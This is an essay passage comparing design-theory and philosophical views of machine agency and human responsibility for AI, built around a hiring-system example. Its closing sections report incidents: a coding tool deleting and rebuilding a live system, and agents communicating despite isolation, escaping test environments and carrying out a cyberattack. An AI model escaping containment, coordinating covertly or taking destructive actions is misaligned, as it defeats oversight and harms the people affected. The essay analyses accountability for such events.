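Kuijer and Giaccardi could accept most of this. They too warn against discussing technology in human terms, and they trace the thermostat's settings to its designers. Van Dijk allows careful metaphors and praises earlier work in which Giaccardi and colleagues filmed from the position of household objects. His criticism applies more strongly to the "worldview" of things. But his cat example does not cover every kind of learning. In the project with older people, the researchers used unsupervised machine learning, in which software groups data that people have not labelled. Nobody chose the groupings in advance, although people chose the objects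 and sensors, and only the residents could explain what the patterns meant.

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) objects to this whole outlook. She argues that an agent must have forethought and intentions and be able to regulate and reflect on itself, and that machines lack these capacities. In her view, describing people and AI as collaborators therefore treats unequal things as equals, and she links this to a posthumanist agenda of "de-centring the human". She argues that AI should remain a tool under firm human control.

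Giaccardi and Redström could accept the definition and keep their argument, which does not depend on things having intentions. The claim about forethought is also harder to defend now that AI systems plan and carry out long tasks. The remaining dispute is over the word "tool". Margaryan uses it partly to say how people ought to treat AI, but calling an appliance a tool does not give its owner control over it if its behaviour changes unnoticed. She herself warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into such tools, a concern close to Kuijer and Giaccardi's about thermostats.

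Timaite and Castelle present the harder objection because they share the premise that agency is relational. They argue that agency makes no sense without social accountability. Others must be able to praise or blame an agent, ask it for reasons, and hold that it has rights and duties. They compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found an element of accountability in only one. As a test for today's AI agents, they ask whether a user would give one a present and expect something in return. They also fear "agency washing", in which companies escape liability by attributing actions to their products.

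By this standard a thermostat is not an agent, no matter how much of the heating it controls. Kuijer and Giaccardi would lose little by giving up the word, because they already direct the resident's complaint to the designers. Giaccardi and Redström would lose more. They write that "things make and use things, too", by logics that escape human awareness, and that people and things become "mutually compromised". They mention accountability mainly to say that design involves more than accountability, and they do not say which people should answer for what a thing makes.

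## Human control of AI and responsibility for what it does

In their 2020 essay, Giaccardi and Redström objected to ideals of full transparency, explainability and trustworthiness because these assume that "only humans make and use things and can therefore control them". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), which Giaccardi co-wrote, is about which people should answer for what AI does. It seems at first to contradict the essay, because it argues that people should ultimately remain in control of AI systems and be morally responsible for them.

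Giaccardi was one of that paper's thirteen authors but not one of its five lead authors, and Redström was not involved. Any difference between the texts may therefore reflect a compromise among engineers, philosophers and designers more than a change in her views. The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the essay objects to *full* transparency and considers how products could keep "some" of it while their circumstances change.

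### Tracking and tracing

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to prevent responsibility gaps, in which an automated system causes harm and no person properly bears responsibility for it. A gap can arise when a system learns behaviour that its maker could not foresee and its users could not influence or even notice. Part of the difficulty is that design may overlap with use, and they cite the 2020 essay for this. They add that the overlap can involve people who never chose the product, such as pedestrians who encounter an automated car.

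The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, the second of whom also co-wrote the 2022 paper, gave it two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it may have.

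Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A hiring program that tracked suitability would raise a candidate's score for a better answer, but not for better lighting. Tracing fails if, for example, the only person supervising an automated car does not understand traffic rules.

Tracking resembles Giaccardi and Redström's proposal that designers treat networked things as "responsive entities" and evaluate them against the values, norms and interests of the place where they operate. Their essay has no counterpart to tracing, which requires a particular person who understands the system.

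### Four properties and a hiring system

The two conditions do not specify what an engineer should build, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from them. They illustrate these with two examples, one of which is an imagined company that uses AI to screen job applicants. Candidates record video answers to set questions, and a program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The program was trained on interviews with current employees and on those employees' annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists the candidates who reach it. Candidates never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation. The employer hopes to save money on screening staff and to increase diversity.

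The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and conditions in which the automation should work, and outside them the driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose also specifying what a system ought and ought not to do. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves. A company that took the applicants' reason seriously might score what they say but not their faces, and it would have to build that limit into the program. Because people disagree about morals, the boundary will stay blurred, and people must judge the difficult cases, including whether to use AI at all.

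The second property is that people and AI have compatible representations, or working pictures, of the task and of each other's limits. Here they need to mean the same thing by competence. If managers have tended to reward confident talkers, the program may treat a confident voice as a sign of teamwork, while an applicant thinks teamwork means listening. The employer may also be wrong to expect less bias from a program that learned from its managers' past judgements. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues describe a real program at Amazon for rating applicants, which penalised CVs containing the word "women's" and was eventually shut down.

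The third property is that the responsibility of the people in charge should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. The hiring manager has the authority to set the pass mark and choose whom to hire. But without explanations she cannot tell a sound rejection from a bad one, and if she merely signs the list, blaming her would make her a scapegoat. She would need time, access to the rejected interviews and the power to overrule the program. Candidates also need some ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that candidates can hardly represent themselves without a way to give or receive feedback.

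The fourth property is an explicit link, in both directions, between what the AI does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, even if software carries it out. Others should be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. The company would have to log those decisions, so that someone investigating a rejected applicant's complaint could find the manager who set the pass mark and whoever chose the annual evaluations as training data.

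Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and do not say how much of each is enough. They developed the properties through discussion and did not test them on a working system. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee fairness. An employer could have all four properties in place and still discriminate on purpose, though it would be clear who was to blame.

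### What the essay would add or dispute

Giaccardi and Redström would probably look beyond the single interview. Suppose the employer retrains the program every year on its newest staff, whom the program itself selected, and applicants start taking lessons in how to sound like them. After five years the workforce is more uniform, although nobody decided it should be. Giaccardi and Redström call for design methods that can "understand and repair inappropriate actions by things", which here would mean watching for this drift and correcting it.

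The 2022 paper has room for such work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the relevant reasons to change over time, and they call for "designing for emergence", which means creating conditions in which good behaviour is likely to arise, since nobody can specify every interaction in advance. The two texts compare as follows:

| Point | The 2020 essay | The 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| When design takes place | Design time and use time merge | Design may overlap with use, and the properties apply throughout a system's life |
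| Decisions passed to developers or machines | Should be "explicit and contestable" | People must be able to overrule the AI, and candidates need feedback |
| Basis of design | What it "might become as opposed to what it should be" | What the system "ought to do", within moral limits |
| Tracing outcomes to people | Things follow logics that escape human awareness | Links must be "explicit, explainable and inspectable" |
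| Responsibility | An ability to respond, which things share | "A human-only quality" |

The disagreement about inspectable links depends partly on what people are supposed to inspect. A log can record who set the pass mark without explaining how the program weighs a smile, so the company could keep one without achieving full transparency. The doubts raised in the essay matter more in the retraining example, where the log might contain dozens of reasonable decisions, none of which accounts for the uniform workforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise this as the "problem of many things", in which several technologies influence one another, and they think solving it will require changes to organisations and policy as well as software.

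Later work at Delft found further problems with both conditions. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a doctoral thesis supervised by two of the 2022 paper's authors, argues that tracking requires too much of designers, who cannot know every relevant reason in advance, so people need ways to contest a system throughout its life. The thesis therefore makes the right to challenge a central requirement, whereas the 2022 paper treats it mostly as overruling and feedback.

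Kuilman also doubts that tracing can settle who is responsible from who caused an outcome and who knew about it. A product may invite its user to act in a certain way without forcing her, and its designer may have been unable to foresee the result. Kuilman concludes that tracing needs normative conditions, meaning standards for who *ought* to answer for the outcome. In the thesis's Dutch summary, Kuilman suggests that those who profit from a technology's influence on users bear the most responsibility for it. In the hiring case, that would be the company selling the program.

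### Sharing the work and sharing the blame

One way to reconcile the two texts is to separate who does the work from who takes the blame. A program and a recruiter can share the work of sifting five hundred interviews, as co-performance suggests, while the employer and the supplier answer for the result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to this when they grant AI ability and authority, but not responsibility. The essay's idea of "response-ability" does not rule out this separation, because it does not specify who takes the blame. But that omission does not imply agreement, and neither text draws the distinction in these words, so this reading is an interpretation.

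The reconciliation is harder to extend to *Doing responsibilities in entangled worlds* (Fuchsberger and Frauenberger, 2023), which Giaccardi and Redström later included in their special issue. Fuchsberger and Frauenberger treat responsibility as something done within relations, from the first stages of innovation through design and into use. In a passage that Giaccardi and colleagues quote with approval, they distinguish shared from distributed responsibility. If responsibility is distributed, an employer might accept 60 per cent of it and leave the rest to the supplier and the program, whereas if it is shared, "no actor, human or not, can withdraw from doing responsibilities".

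For people, this is a demanding and useful rule. The employer could not excuse itself by pointing to the supplier's share, and the supplier could not stop caring after the sale. The rule is much less clear when applied to the program. Engineers could make it refer doubtful cases to a recruiter, and in that sense it would take part in acting responsibly. But that would be the engineers' decision, and a rejected applicant could not sensibly blame the program if it failed. Read more literally, the phrase "human or not" contradicts the claim that only humans can be responsible.

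Giaccardi's more recent language is further from that of the 2022 paper. In *Design After Extraction*, the abstract of a conference talk, Giaccardi (2025) writes that "our instinct for control only exacerbates complexity" and describes design as "humble and adaptive attunement". The warning has some merit, since an employer that buys a second program to check the first for bias now has two programs to understand. But Giaccardi gives no example in the abstract and doesn't discuss responsibility there. She seems to use "control" to mean mastering a complicated world, whereas in the 2022 paper it means that systems respond to moral reasons and that somebody answers for them. Someone could give up the first kind of control and keep the second, though Giaccardi doesn't say whether she does.

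### Whether talk of machine agency protects companies

Medsker and Virmani (2026) share Timaite and Castelle's fear of "agency washing". In *The accountability vacuum*, they argue that "autonomous" has two incompatible meanings. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. When a company attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous" behaviour, it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

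They cite a 2024 case about Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that Moffatt had unusual advantages, since his loss was easy to identify and had one clear cause.

Blaming a person can be just as evasive. Medsker and Virmani report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro responded to a software defect by deleting and rebuilding a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage. Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad, although the engineer had no chance to interrupt the tool. Medsker and Virmani say that people overseeing such systems need information about what the AI proposes and whether it is reversible, time to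 consider it, and a power to refuse that the software cannot bypass. These requirements show what the 2022 paper's third property could mean in practice.

Fritz and colleagues direct a similar objection at philosophers who call computer systems moral agents. Luciano Floridi, for example, would count a recruitment program as a moral agent because it interacts, adapts, works by itself and has morally important effects. He holds that it is not responsible for those effects but is "accountable", in that people may modify or delete it. Fritz and colleagues reply that people can switch off a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, and that calling it one may lead people to excuse those responsible too soon. Their list of candidates for responsibility already has eight entries, from the people who wrote the algorithm to the managers who adopt it.

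Giaccardi and Redström do not call things moral agents, so this criticism does not refute them. But they do not say who should be held responsible, which leaves room for the same excuse.

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, defend the posthumanist side by arguing that accountability can follow relations. They accept that people must supervise machines, and they want to keep the distinction between people and things. But they warn that if the law looks only for a human action to blame, software failures may leave victims without compensation and give producers and operators the wrong incentives. They draw on the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who distinguish three risks:

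- A program makes an independent decision that the person relying on it could not predict.
- A person and a program work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions.
- Many programs interact in ways so opaque that nobody can identify who is liable.

This reply is strongest where no individual was at fault. If a recruiter and a program together turned away a good candidate, a court could hold the employer liable without deciding which of them made the mistake. That would treat the decision as a joint one and still make an organisation pay. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte are less convincing when they say that a robot must be accountable for its own decisions, and cite a European Parliament report that proposed making advanced robots "electronic persons" who pay for damage. A robot has no money unless someone provides it. If its owner provided too little and the law made no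 one else pay, the robot's legal status would protect the owner, as the critics fear.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

A 2026 incident is a harder test than a hiring program. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated.

According to the 2022 paper, the people in charge should have defined beforehand what the agents could and ought to do, and built those limits into the system. Someone would need to understand what the agents were doing and have enough time and authority to stop them. Afterwards, there should be a record of who decided how to isolate and monitor the agents.

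Giaccardi and Redström would have staff study the agents as a group, because checking each one separately can miss what passes between them. Their essay describes things interacting "without us being aware of the exchanges taking place", which fits the incident well. They do not say who should halt a test. Under Fuchsberger and Frauenberger's rule, no team could excuse itself by saying that isolation was another team's job. The words "or not" might mean training agents to report forbidden contact, but people would still have to decide on that training and take responsibility if it failed.

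After its agents escaped from test environments that summer, OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Someone persuaded by Giaccardi's talk might warn that people could misjudge each new barrier too, which is a reason not to rely on barriers alone. But attunement gives staff no rule for when to shut the agents down.

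In November, California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities, but no agents, over a cyberattack that the company's agents carried out in July. The attorney general alleged that OpenAI had failed to monitor its experiments adequately. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, it does not make anyone else responsible for OpenAI's tests.

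Because one company ran all these agents, looking for responsible people and following the relations between things both lead to that company. The two approaches could give different results if agents from five companies caused harm together while each company followed sensible rules. Tracing the relations would then turn up five sets of defensible decisions, and the victim would still need a rule about who pays.
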